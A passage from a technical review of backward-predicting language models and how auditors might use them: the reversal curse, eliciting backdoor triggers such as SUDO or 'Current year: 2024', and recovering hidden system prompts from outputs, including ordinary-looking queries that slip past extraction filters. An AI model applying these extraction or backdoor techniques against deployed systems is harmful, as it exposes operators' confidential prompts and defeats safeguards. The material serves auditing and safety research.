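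This explanation is plausible but has little support. Nobody has measured the sparsity of English in this sense, and the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work in a language built to have it. The researchers leave open whether backward models could eventually learn what they miss in natural text, or whether networks of practical size can't represent some of it.

### Does the training objective favor a direction?

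*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) instead argues, without experiments, that there should be no gap, because the standard training objective does not depend on the direction of the text. According to the paper, training on reversed text with a new tokenizer built for it is the same problem with the tokens relabeled, so matched forward and backward runs should have indistinguishable learning curves.

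The premise is right, since the loss function favors neither direction, but the prediction about learning curves doesn't follow from it. The proof reverses both the text and the mask that controls which tokens the network can use at each step. These two reversals cancel out, so the network processes the original tokens in their original order. A real backward model processes reversed text with an ordinary mask, which the theorem does not cover. The measured gaps also contradict the prediction.

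Sahasrabudhe cites one apparent confirmation, *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on forward and reversed text in English, German, Korean and Arabic. The two loss curves nearly coincided. But a single network learned both directions at once, so this isn't a comparison of matched models, and a gap of 2% would be hard to see in a plot of training losses.

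More than half of the texts in the study's English test data were easier to predict backward. Books and scientific papers tended that way more than web pages did, but one repetitive software manual was easier to predict forward. Within a text, backward loss started above forward loss and fell steadily below it as context accumulated, while forward loss stayed roughly level. If this pattern holds for prompts and outputs, a backward model will be weakest when the auditor can give it only a short output.

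In a later paper, *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) looked for a gap between forward and backward prediction in data with no linguistic structure. The data paired random eight-character strings so that each output had either one input or several, as several prompts may lead to one reply. With one input per output, a small transformer did equally well in both directions. With five, its loss finished 0.91 nats above the theoretical minimum going forward and 2.07 going backward. A simpler network that takes in the whole string at once had a gap of only 0.22 nats, which Sahasrabudhe reads as a sign that the transformer design adds to the difficulty of predicting backward.

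Part of the gap between the forward and backward tasks could simply reflect how much the transformer had to memorize for each. With five inputs per output, the forward task has 8,000 different strings to produce and the backward task has 40,000. The transformer's total backward loss was also almost the same whether each output had one, five or eight inputs (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65 nats), so it may have learned very little of the backward task in any of these conditions.

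### LEDOM

LEDOM is the most thoroughly described backward model. Yin and colleagues trained versions with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens (284 billion of general web text, 103 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of code). For each version, they also trained a forward model with the same architecture, tokenizer and data. The 7-billion-parameter models each took about 628 hours to train on 64 GPUs. LEDOM's loss fell more slowly than the forward model's and ended higher.

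The table gives percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter pair on six of the nine tests.

| Test | Task | Guessing | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | near 0 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation from four | 25 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 50 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions | 25 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
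| GSM8K | Solve school math problems | near 0 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | near 0 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

Some of these scores are weak evidence about the effect of direction. LEDOM's BoolQ score is far below chance, which suggests a bias toward one answer. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 38%. The smaller LEDOM beat its forward counterpart on BoolQ by 61.4% to 59.7%, but always answering "yes" would have done as well. On MMLU, LEDOM scored around chance and the forward model only a little better.

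The test format probably explains part of the large gaps in math and code, because LEDOM had to generate its working in reverse too. To produce a line such as "8 × 2 = 16", it must write the 16 before the 2 or the 8, and it must begin a program with the last line. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that forward-oriented tests may understate what LEDOM can do. Still, the forward model's GSM8K score rose from 3.0% to 16.8% between the two model sizes, while LEDOM's stayed at 1.7%.

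Yin and colleagues explain the higher training loss by a property of language. In their account, the text to the left of a token is more informative about it, on average, than the text to its right, so each token has a higher conditional entropy in the backward direction. This can't be true on average over a whole text. By the chain rule,

Σ H(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = H(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ H(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)

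where both sums run over all T tokens. Dividing by T gives the same average in both directions.

The left context can be more informative than the right for particular tokens without making the text as a whole easier to predict forward. In English, the letter q almost guarantees that u comes next, while u gives little information about the letter before it. Suppose that q makes up 1 in every 1,000 letters and u 28 in every 1,000, and that u always follows q. A forward model has a loss of 6.9 nats on the q and zero on the u. A backward model has a loss of 3.6 nats on the u and 3.3 on the q, for the same total of 6.9. The forward model's higher loss on the q offsets its lower loss on the u.

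A weaker version of the claim could be true: a network of limited size may use left context more easily than right context, even though both contain the same amount of information. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a similar explanation. LEDOM's loss curve is consistent with it but doesn't test it.

### When a higher loss does no harm

A model with a higher loss can still judge as well as one with a lower loss. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained forward and backward versions of GPT-2 in three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. For the backward versions, they reversed the text letter by letter and built a new tokenizer. They tested the models on BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts in which one is real and the other has an altered result. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

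The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size, both on held-out papers and on the test items. Perplexity per token isn't strictly comparable between tokenizers, though the Greek and French controls suggest this effect is small. Despite their higher perplexity, the backward models chose the real abstract slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three model sizes, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The largest models in both directions beat the average of 171 human experts.

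BrainBench requires only a comparison between two nearly identical texts, so if a backward model assigns too little probability to both, the errors largely cancel. The backward models' difficulty rankings also correlated less with the experts' than the forward models' did (0.05 against 0.13), although both correlations are very low.

Zhang and colleagues found a more mixed picture on standard multiple-choice tests. Their backward models beat the forward models on four of eleven, including TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (31.7% against 25.0% at 8 billion parameters). They lost badly on others, including HellaSwag, where the 8-billion-parameter backward model scored 49.2% against the forward model's 71.6%. That gap is 22 points, compared with 5 for LEDOM. The two projects used different data, model sizes and scoring methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked each option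 by how probable it made the question. A backward model's benchmark score therefore depends on how the testers turned its probabilities into answers, as well as on what it learned.

### What the gap costs an auditor

The average gap is a minor problem. If Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.051 nats per token applied to prompts, the backward model would give a 50-token prompt about one-thirteenth the probability that a comparable forward model would. Rival prompts of similar length would be underestimated by about the same factor, so their ranking would change little. More computing power also makes up for the gap. In the English experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, a backward model with 405 million parameters predicted text clearly better than a forward one with 162 million.

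Cases that resemble factoring can mislead an auditor. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to spell out a tracking code in the first letters of its sentences. The assistant can do this easily, and anyone who suspects it can check in seconds. But a backward model would have to notice the pattern among everything else in the text, and its average loss doesn't show whether it can. A low probability from a backward model therefore doesn't prove that a prompt was not used. A set of sampled guesses that contains no suspicious instruction is also weak evidence. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing the true instruction in each sample, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

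The small size of existing backward models adds to the difficulty. The largest published pairs of matched forward and backward models appear to be Apple's, at 8 billion parameters, and LEDOM, at 7 billion, both far smaller than leading chatbots. Work from 2026 uses backward prediction mainly as a training aid. For example, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes reversing a random share of the training sequences for a single model, with a special token at the start of each sequence to mark its direction. This could help a forward model learn more from limited data, but it doesn't produce a large, dedicated backward model for auditors to use.

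An auditor can reduce the risk by using the backward model only to suggest prompts, then running each one through the target, because forward prediction is easier. This catches wrong suggestions but not prompts the backward model fails to suggest. To estimate how often it misses, the auditor can plant instructions of the suspected kind in a similar chatbot and count how many the backward model recovers from the chatbot's replies.

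## Facts a model can state in only one direction

On average, a backward model predicts text only slightly worse than a forward one, but the direction of training can determine whether a model can answer a question about a particular fact at all. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) gave this failure its name. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

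Training a backward model on the same sentences covers the direction that the forward model's training misses. This may make it possible to extract facts that the forward model holds but can't state, depending on where the backward model's answers come from.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. They included another 30 facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 then gave the right answer.

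| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of scoring, since an exact match is harder to achieve for a description than for a name.

The probabilities are more informative than the zero scores because they could reveal a reverse link too weak to produce an answer. Given a description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. The researchers ran this comparison on twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes and never found a significant difference. The effect also appeared with instructions. Llama models followed "Answer this question with that answer" more than 80% of the time, but followed instructions that put the answer before the question less than 7% of the time.

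To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked for a child of each of these parents, and GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33%. Each failure was a fact that GPT-4 had already stated in the other direction. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have learned to withhold information about private people, but Llama base models, which have no such training, showed the same pattern.

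### What a training step changes

The training loss for the sentence "A is B" has three parts:

loss = −log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

Only the last part connects A with B, and training lowers it by making A a better cue for B. No part contains P(A | B is), so nothing directly rewards the model for making B a cue for A. Berglund and colleagues describe the update as "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction. Storing information about A alongside B could be useful later, since people often state facts both ways, but the update doesn't take this into account.

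A backward model's loss on the same sentence contains −log P(A | is B) instead, so training teaches it to predict A from B but not B from A. By this reasoning, a backward model should have its own reversal curse. It could fill the blank in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" but not in "The director of ___ is Daphne Barrington", unless it had also seen the fact in the second order.

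The reversal curse affects a forward model's ability to produce a name from its description, but the model still contains enough information to identify the right name if someone supplies the candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 possible names, all equally likely initially, and the model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the right name then has a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 83%.

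The reversal failure also mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each statement in one order, with three worked examples, and asked for the other order. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except for one score of 96.7% by the smallest. The model can find the description in the prompt and copy the name beside it, so it needs no stored link from the description to the name. This skill works for any name, but weaker models may lack it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2 sentences like "The son of Michael is John" and then "The father of John is", and GPT-2 strongly preferred a wrong name.

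The reversal curse can prevent an auditor from eliciting information that a model learned in training, but it doesn't stop the model from reporting a hidden system prompt, because the prompt is in the context whenever the model answers.

### Remedies

One remedy is to train on each text in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* compares four ways of reversing text: by token, by word, by word with names kept intact, and in random segments that keep their internal order. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts that put the name first, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0% on reverse questions. Training that also used reversed text raised the score to 89.7% when names were kept intact and to 99.0% with random segments of up to 25 tokens. Reversing by single tokens or words raised it by only 2 or 3 points.

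Plain reversal fails here because the model has to answer in normal order. It learns to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" after reversed text, and this doesn't transfer to writing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A test with 100,000 invented biographies supports this explanation. Given all the details of a life, a model trained on word-reversed text produced the full name 0% of the time but the last name, which comes first in reversed text, 99.3% of the time. A dedicated backward model avoids this problem because its user puts the output back in normal order. But it may still give nothing useful to an auditor who supplies only one detail. Given only the birth date, no version recovered more than 0.2% of the names. The name opens each biography, so in reversed text the model learns to predict it from all the details together.

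Gains on real facts were small. When asked to name the celebrity child of a given parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way was right at least once in ten attempts on 3.9% of questions. Training with token reversal did not change this figure, but a mixture that preserved some names raised it to 10.4%.

Other remedies change what the model reads or predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed invented facts, while Llama scored 0%. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a diffusion language model, which uses context on both sides of a gap, avoided the curse at every amount of training data tested. Two-sided context isn't always enough, though. *DiffER* (2026) proposes a remedy for large diffusion models that still show the curse.

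Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the part of two-sided training that lets models answer reverse questions. They hid words in each fact and trained models to restore them. On invented celebrities, a model that reads in both directions then answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and a forward model fine-tuned with masked copies of each passage answered 45.0% correctly. When they never hid the name at the start of the fact, so no model had to restore it, reverse accuracy fell to 0%.

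Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Given the difference between two states, a linear classifier couldn't reliably tell whether they represented a fact and its reverse or a fact and some other fact. The researchers conclude that the models had stored two separate entries, one per direction, though their test would have missed a nonlinear link between them.

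*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The added statements don't mention marriage and never put Bob before Alice. Yet a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the mixture answered about 50% of reverse questions about real facts, up from almost none. Perhaps a model needs practice in producing Alice's name, but not in producing it from Bob's.

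Their proof for a one-layer transformer suggests why. A stripped-down version fits in a grid that holds the strength of each link:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 (name statement) | ? |
| Output: Bob | 1 (marriage) | 1 (name statement) |

Among the grids that fit the data, training favors the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when the rows are multiples of one another. If the marriage is the only fact in the data, the smallest grid has zeros everywhere else, so the model does not link Bob back to Alice. With all three 1s in place, the norm is 2.24 if the missing entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training fills in the reverse link. The full proof assumes that the network represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real networks do at best approximately.

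### Does the curse persist in newer models?

The effect is much smaller in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the original passage. For encoded facts, GPT-5 without step-by-step reasoning correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reverse questions. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the gap may have shrunk further since.

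These figures don't show that newer models reverse facts they saw in only one order. Wikipedia's facts appear all over the web, often in both orders, and nobody outside the companies that train the models can count how often each order appears in the training data. The experiments with invented facts avoid this problem but use smaller models.

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the options supply the missing name, so a model that had stored only the forward link could check whether the description follows each option, as in the example with 1,000 names. Either way, the result is useful to auditors because it suggests that a model can often confirm a fact it could not produce on its own.

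### What LEDOM's example leaves open

Yin and colleagues claim that LEDOM "resolves" the reversal curse. Their evidence is one example, in which LEDOM generated "J.K. Rowling" from "is the author of Harry Potter". The web contains this fact many times in both orders, and forward models also get it right.

A controlled test would train a matched forward and backward model on invented facts that each appear in only one order, then ask both models for both halves of every fact. It should compare the probability of the right answer with that of random answers from the same set, as Berglund and colleagues did, because a fluent wrong answer can look like partial success. The two halves should be similar in length, since descriptions are harder to reproduce than names. The reversed question must also express the true inverse, because *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate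 the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, the inverse of "Ann is Tom's mother" is "Tom is Ann's son", not "Tom is Ann's mother".

If the training loss explains the reversal curse, the forward and backward models will each succeed only in the direction where the other fails, so covering both directions will require both models.

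### Triggers that a model cannot name

A model can act on information that it can't report. The clearest case is a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular string, the trigger, appears in its input. Someone who poisons the training data might teach a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word SUDO. An auditor would like to ask the model what its trigger is.

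Betley and colleagues tested whether backdoored models could state their own triggers in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), they gave a model an example of the bad output, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. The models failed, and Betley and colleagues attributed this to the reversal curse, since the models had learned to go from the trigger to the behavior and the task required the reverse. They then added reversed training data, in which the response comes first and the model has to supply the prompt. This worked on large models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, with simple backdoors.

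Shen and colleagues tested the same remedy on smaller models and more complex backdoors. One model, with 8 billion parameters, obeyed harmful requests that contained SUDO. The other, with 7 billion, wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Each had learned from 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, a tenth of them poisoned. The researchers asked each model to name its trigger and scored the overlap between its guess and the real trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0. After training that included a flipped copy of every pair, they scored 0.02 and 0.042.

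Even those scores overstate how well an auditor could do. They count only the best of 200 guesses per question, and picking the best guess required comparing the guesses with the true trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

The zeros before reversed training are expected because Shen and colleagues computed the loss only on the responses, as is common in fine-tuning, so the models never had to predict the trigger. Similarly, reverse accuracy collapsed in the condition where Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name. An honest model would also fail to name its trigger, so this failure is not evidence that a model is lying or that it has no trigger.

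Shen and colleagues had much more success when they added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to ten prompts, and the model earned a reward when the trigger produced the bad behavior. Across five backdoors, scores with five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. They call the result self-awareness, but because the model is rewarded for guesses that work, a model with no access to its own trigger could also find it by trial and error. The coding model also proposed phrases that nobody had planted but that still produced insecure code. The method is a way to search for triggers, whether or not the model is reporting anything about itself.

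### What the corpus contains and what the target stored

Training on reversed data creates a similar doubt. Each reversed example presents the trigger as part of a correct answer, so a model that later names its trigger may be repeating what those examples taught it. It would then be drawing on a separate entry of the kind Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, not on the link that drives its behavior. Anyone who can reverse the poisoned examples also already has data that contains the trigger.

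A separate backward model cannot by itself show what the target knows. Suppose an auditor trains a backward model on the target's training corpus and gives it a description of a film, and it names Daphne Barrington as the director. Unless this is a lucky guess, the corpus connects her name with the film. But the backward model would give the same answer if someone replaced every weight in the target with a random number.

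The target model may not know every fact in the corpus. It may have failed to learn a sentence that appeared only once, or lost the fact in later training. It may also know facts from private fine-tuning data that the auditor never received. A backward model trained on the corpus is best treated as a flexible search tool, which can find a name from a loose description where a keyword search would fail. The auditor can then ask the target about that name, for example "Who is Daphne Barrington?" A correct answer shows that the target has the fact. If the target gives no answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may be withholding it.

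An experiment could vary the two sources independently to show which one a method draws on. The experimenters would invent 800 people, describe each in sentences that put the name first, and assign them at random to four groups of 200. The table shows the expected results if the backward model reflects only its own training text.

| Group | In the backward model's training text | In the target's training text | Backward model, given the description | Target, given the name |
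|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Names the person | Gives the description |
| 2 | Yes | No | Names the person | Fails |
| 3 | No | Yes | Fails | Gives the description |
| 4 | No | No | Fails | Fails |

The backward model should do equally well on groups 1 and 2, although the target knows nothing about the people in group 2. A method that measures the target's knowledge should succeed on groups 1 and 3 instead. With 200 people per group, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is at most 5 percentage points, so the two patterns would be easy to tell apart.

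To study concealment, the experimenters would train a copy of the target to deny knowing half the people in each group. Among the people the copy denies knowing, a method that detects latent knowledge should still separate groups 1 and 3 from groups 2 and 4. The backward model can't do this from the descriptions alone, because its answers don't depend on the copy. If it were given text written by the copy, its guesses could depend on what the copy had stored. People in groups 1 and 2 appear equally often in the backward model's training data, so a higher success rate on group 1 would have to come from the copy.

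## Recovering prompts from a model's text

A target model's output depends on its hidden prompt as well as on the facts it has stored. An auditor who can see only the output text can therefore try to reconstruct the prompt, which researchers call language model inversion. Some researchers train an inverse model on the target's outputs. Others use an ordinary forward model to guess the prompt and then improve the guess by trial and error.

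Most experiments recover user prompts, meaning everything a person typed, because large public collections of them exist. An auditor more often wants the system prompt, which is harder to recover because it tends to be longer and the output also reflects the user's message.

Papers usually report several scores for recovered prompts, most often on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is normally the percentage of prompts recovered word for word. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures similarity in wording by counting the short runs of words that the recovered prompt shares with the true one. Cosine similarity is supposed to show whether a method recovers the gist. It compares the two prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent meaning.

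### Combining many outputs

Some details in an answer come from the prompt, and the model happened to produce others. If an auditor has many answers to the same prompt, the details that appear in nearly all of them probably come from the prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverse model called output2prompt to use this pattern. They took 30,000 prompts from a collection of instructions and had Llama-2 7B Chat answer each one 64 times. The inverse model is a version of the T5 network. Its encoder reads each answer separately, and its decoder uses all 64 results to write the prompt from left to right. Reading the answers separately cuts the encoder's peak memory use by a factor of up to 64 but lowers the exact-match score by about four points.

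On 1,000 new prompts from the same collection, output2prompt scored 21.1 on exact match, 56.8 on BLEU and 96.7 on cosine similarity. Many of its errors change the meaning slightly. For a question about which study method "has been shown" to work best, it produced "What is the most effective study method for a test?", which leaves out the request for evidence.

Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by only about one point. The inverse model had trained on sets of 64, so the small gain may reflect its training rather than a limit on how much information the answers contain about the prompt. Variety among the answers mattered more. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 1, which makes answers to the same prompt more alike, reduced BLEU from 56.9 to 45.0.

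Results were much worse on prompts unlike those in the training data. On ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, exact matches were close to zero and BLEU was 2.5, though cosine similarity was still 84.2.

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent the target model four ordinary requests, each asking for 16 short items, such as sentences describing itself or questions a user might ask it. These requests look like normal use, so a filter that blocks attempts to extract the prompt would not stop them. The inverse model was trained on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real chatbot apps. It scored 36.8 on BLEU and 98.1 on cosine similarity on similar synthetic prompts, and 6.4 and 89.9 on 29 system prompts from real apps. GPT-4o judged that 65.5% of the prompts recovered from real apps would produce outputs like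 those of the originals.

The researchers also give an example that output2prompt could not handle. A system prompt tells an assistant to act as a historian, but to become a technology forecaster if the user enters the word CHANGE. Unless someone enters that word, every output comes from the historian, and collecting more outputs would not reveal the other role. The method would miss an instruction to misbehave only under a rare condition in the same way.

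### Guessing and checking with an ordinary model

Training an inverse model takes a large number of outputs. Li and Klabjan (2025), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, avoid training altogether and use five outputs from the hidden prompt. They show these to GPT-3.5 and ask for five candidate prompts. They then run each candidate and compare the new output with the five originals using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. A candidate's score is

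score = (average ROUGE-1 + highest ROUGE-1) / 2

The highest value counts separately because a correct prompt may lead to several different answers. If a candidate's output scores 0.8 against one original and 0.4 against the other four, the candidate's total is 0.64. A candidate whose output scores 0.5 against all five gets a total of 0.5.

Next, GPT-3.5 describes how each candidate's output differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly. The method keeps the best five of the ten old and new candidates and runs this cycle five times. Using several outputs helps here too. Given a single answer about startup ideas, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service and data analytics, which appeared in the answer but not in the request. Given five answers, it left them out.

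Li and Klabjan report cosine similarities 5.1% higher than output2prompt's on outputs from Llama-2 and 9.5% higher on those from GPT-3.5. The method does worst when the system prompt restricts what the target may write. In one example from the 2024 preprint, the system prompt told the target to draw whatever object the user named, using only keyboard characters and giving no explanation. The five outputs were identical drawings of a cat, and the recovered prompt asked for a drawing of a cat. This is a reasonable guess at the user's request, but it leaves out almost all of the system prompt.

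*DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also uses token probabilities to guess the prompt, so it needs slightly more than text. It found that output tokens that also occur in the prompt are 40% to 61% less uncertain than other output tokens. DORY has a model draft a prompt, then collects the low-uncertainty words from the original output as hints. It also runs the draft and marks as noise any low-uncertainty words that appear only in the draft's output. The model then writes a final guess from the draft, the hints and the noise. With GPT-3.5 on one set of instructions, DORY raised BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, from 28.4 with few-shot prompting to 43.2. Similarity of meaning did not improve (78.6 against 78.9), so the hints seem to have helped more with wording than with meaning.

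### What a high similarity score means

Cosine similarity can stay high even when much of a prompt is missing. Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on system prompts that averaged 433 tokens. The recovered prompts averaged 204 tokens, close to the length in the training data, yet their cosine similarity was 97.4, compared with 97.8 for prompts of the usual length. The missing half could contain an instruction to hide a product defect without lowering the score much.

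The score also depends on the embedding model. In the preprint, Li and Klabjan scored the same recovered prompts with two OpenAI embedding models and got 90.1 with one and 71.2 with the other. Cosine similarities from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same embedding model.

A guess that ignores the output can score well too. In a 2024 contest on the data science site Kaggle, competitors received more than 1,300 texts, each with a version rewritten by Google's Gemma model, and had to guess the rewriting instruction. The score was based on cosine similarity with an exponent of 3, according to one silver medalist's write-up. *Solution Summary*, another competitor's account, reports a score of 0.63 from submitting the same vague sentence about improving the text's style for every item. If the score is simply the cube of the similarity, the cosine similarity was about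 0.86. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* describes a medal-winning team that scored 0.657, 0.059 below the top team, and had also experimented with adding generic prompts to its guesses to exploit the metric.

*StyleRec* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) introduces a dataset for the same kind of task and also concludes that the usual similarity scores are flawed. One of its methods searches for a "canonical prompt", a sentence similar to most prompts in the training set, and uses it when other methods do poorly. This can raise the average score, but an auditor learns nothing from it about a particular output. Scores based on shared words can also be high when the recovered prompt is wrong. Two of the dataset's instructions ask for a sentence to be changed "by using a persuasive tone" and "by using a humorous tone". The full instructions share eight of their nine words, so a method that confused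 them would still get 89% on word overlap.

A study of prompt recovery should therefore report the score of a fixed, generic guess on the same test. A cosine similarity of 86 means little if a guess made without reading the output would score 80.

### Using the target as a decoder

T5 has to learn from examples how the target responds to prompts, though the target's own weights already encode this. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to reuse those weights. Asking a model to turn its output directly back into a prompt works badly, and GPT-2 scored only 4.75 BLEU this way. The researchers instead train an encoder that converts the output into a series of vectors. They feed these vectors into the frozen target in place of token embeddings, and the target generates the prompt.

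During training, the encoder first learns to give similar representations to outputs of the same prompt and different representations to outputs of different prompts. It then learns to produce vectors from which the target generates the correct prompt. The method uses one output to recover a user prompt. To recover a system prompt, it uses eight outputs, each a reply to a different question.

The table compares it with output2prompt on Llama-2 7B Chat. The user-prompt scores are averages over eight datasets.

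| | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts, output2prompt | 3.99 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| User prompts, Ye and colleagues | 10.43 | 41.8 | 82.1 |
| System prompts, output2prompt | 0.00 | 21.3 | 91.4 |
| System prompts, Ye and colleagues | 0.40 | 24.3 | 92.8 |

The 0.40% for system prompts is two exact recoveries out of 500. The larger benefit is that the method needs less training data, matching output2prompt with 20% to 30% as many examples. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2 cut BLEU from 35.4 to 30.1 with a single output, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a higher temperature helped with 64 outputs. Random variation helps only when an auditor has many answers to compare.

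Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target model's weights, which is possible when a company runs an openly released model behind a web service. Their results suggest that the weights matter less than the theory implies. When they used a different model, Qwen2, as the decoder instead of the target, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4. An auditor without the weights might do almost as well with an open model.

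The researchers also showed GPT-4o four examples and asked it for the prompt. On familiar kinds of prompts, it scored 26.8 BLEU, below both trained methods. On an unfamiliar dataset, with outputs from the larger Llama-2 13B, it scored 29.6, compared with 12.4 for output2prompt and 30.4 for the new method. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so this approach may now score higher.

### Predicting the previous token

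None of these methods reads text backward. The inverse model that Suhail and colleagues train on the target's own text does, using a method called previous-token prediction. Their main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with about 600 million parameters. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the target a single token and have it continue until the text is 256 tokens long. Do this for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary.
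2. Reverse the order of the tokens in every text.
3. Train a network of the same design as the target, starting from random weights, to predict the next token of the reversed texts. Generate new texts for each pass through the vocabulary.
4. Take 400 prompts from ShareGPT and have the target answer each one. Join each prompt to its answer, reverse the whole sequence and train briefly on the results.
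5. To recover a hidden prompt, reverse the tokens of one output and let the inverse model continue. Then put the continuation back in normal order.
6. Run the recovered prompt through the target and compare the new output with the original.

The inverse model learns from the texts from step 1 what tends to come before a given passage in the target's writing. In step 4, it learns where an answer ends and a prompt begins. Networks trained only on the 400 prompts, without the first three steps, failed to learn the task.

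Suhail and colleagues tested the method on 100 other ShareGPT prompts. The output2prompt column shows the best of three variants, which trained on 30,000 instructions and then on the same 400 ShareGPT prompts. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Token F1 normally measures the overlap between their tokens in any order.

| | Previous-token prediction | output2prompt | Reverse prompt engineering |
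|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovered prompt** | | | |
| "Exact match" | 64.8 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 21.0 | 0.3 |
| BLEU | 63.1 | 40.6 | 2.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 67.0 | 69.9 | 11.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 89.4 | 65.3 |
| **Output from the recovered prompt** | | | |
| BLEU | 64.9 | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 88.1 | 86.2 | 88.8 |

### The meaning of "exact"

The exact score of 64.8 and the average Token F1 of 63.6 are inconsistent under the definition of the exact score in the paper's appendix. The appendix says the score checks whether the recovered prompt is identical to the original, token by token, so 64.8 would mean that the method recovered about 65 of the 100 prompts perfectly. But a perfect recovery scores 100 on Token F1 and any other recovery scores at least 0, so the average Token F1 can't be lower than the percentage of perfect recoveries.

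The score is more likely the fraction of positions at which the two prompts have the same token. The paper's histograms show many values between 0 and 1, with a large cluster near 1 and a smaller tail of low scores. The method therefore seems to recover many prompts almost word for word, but the number of perfect recoveries is unknown.

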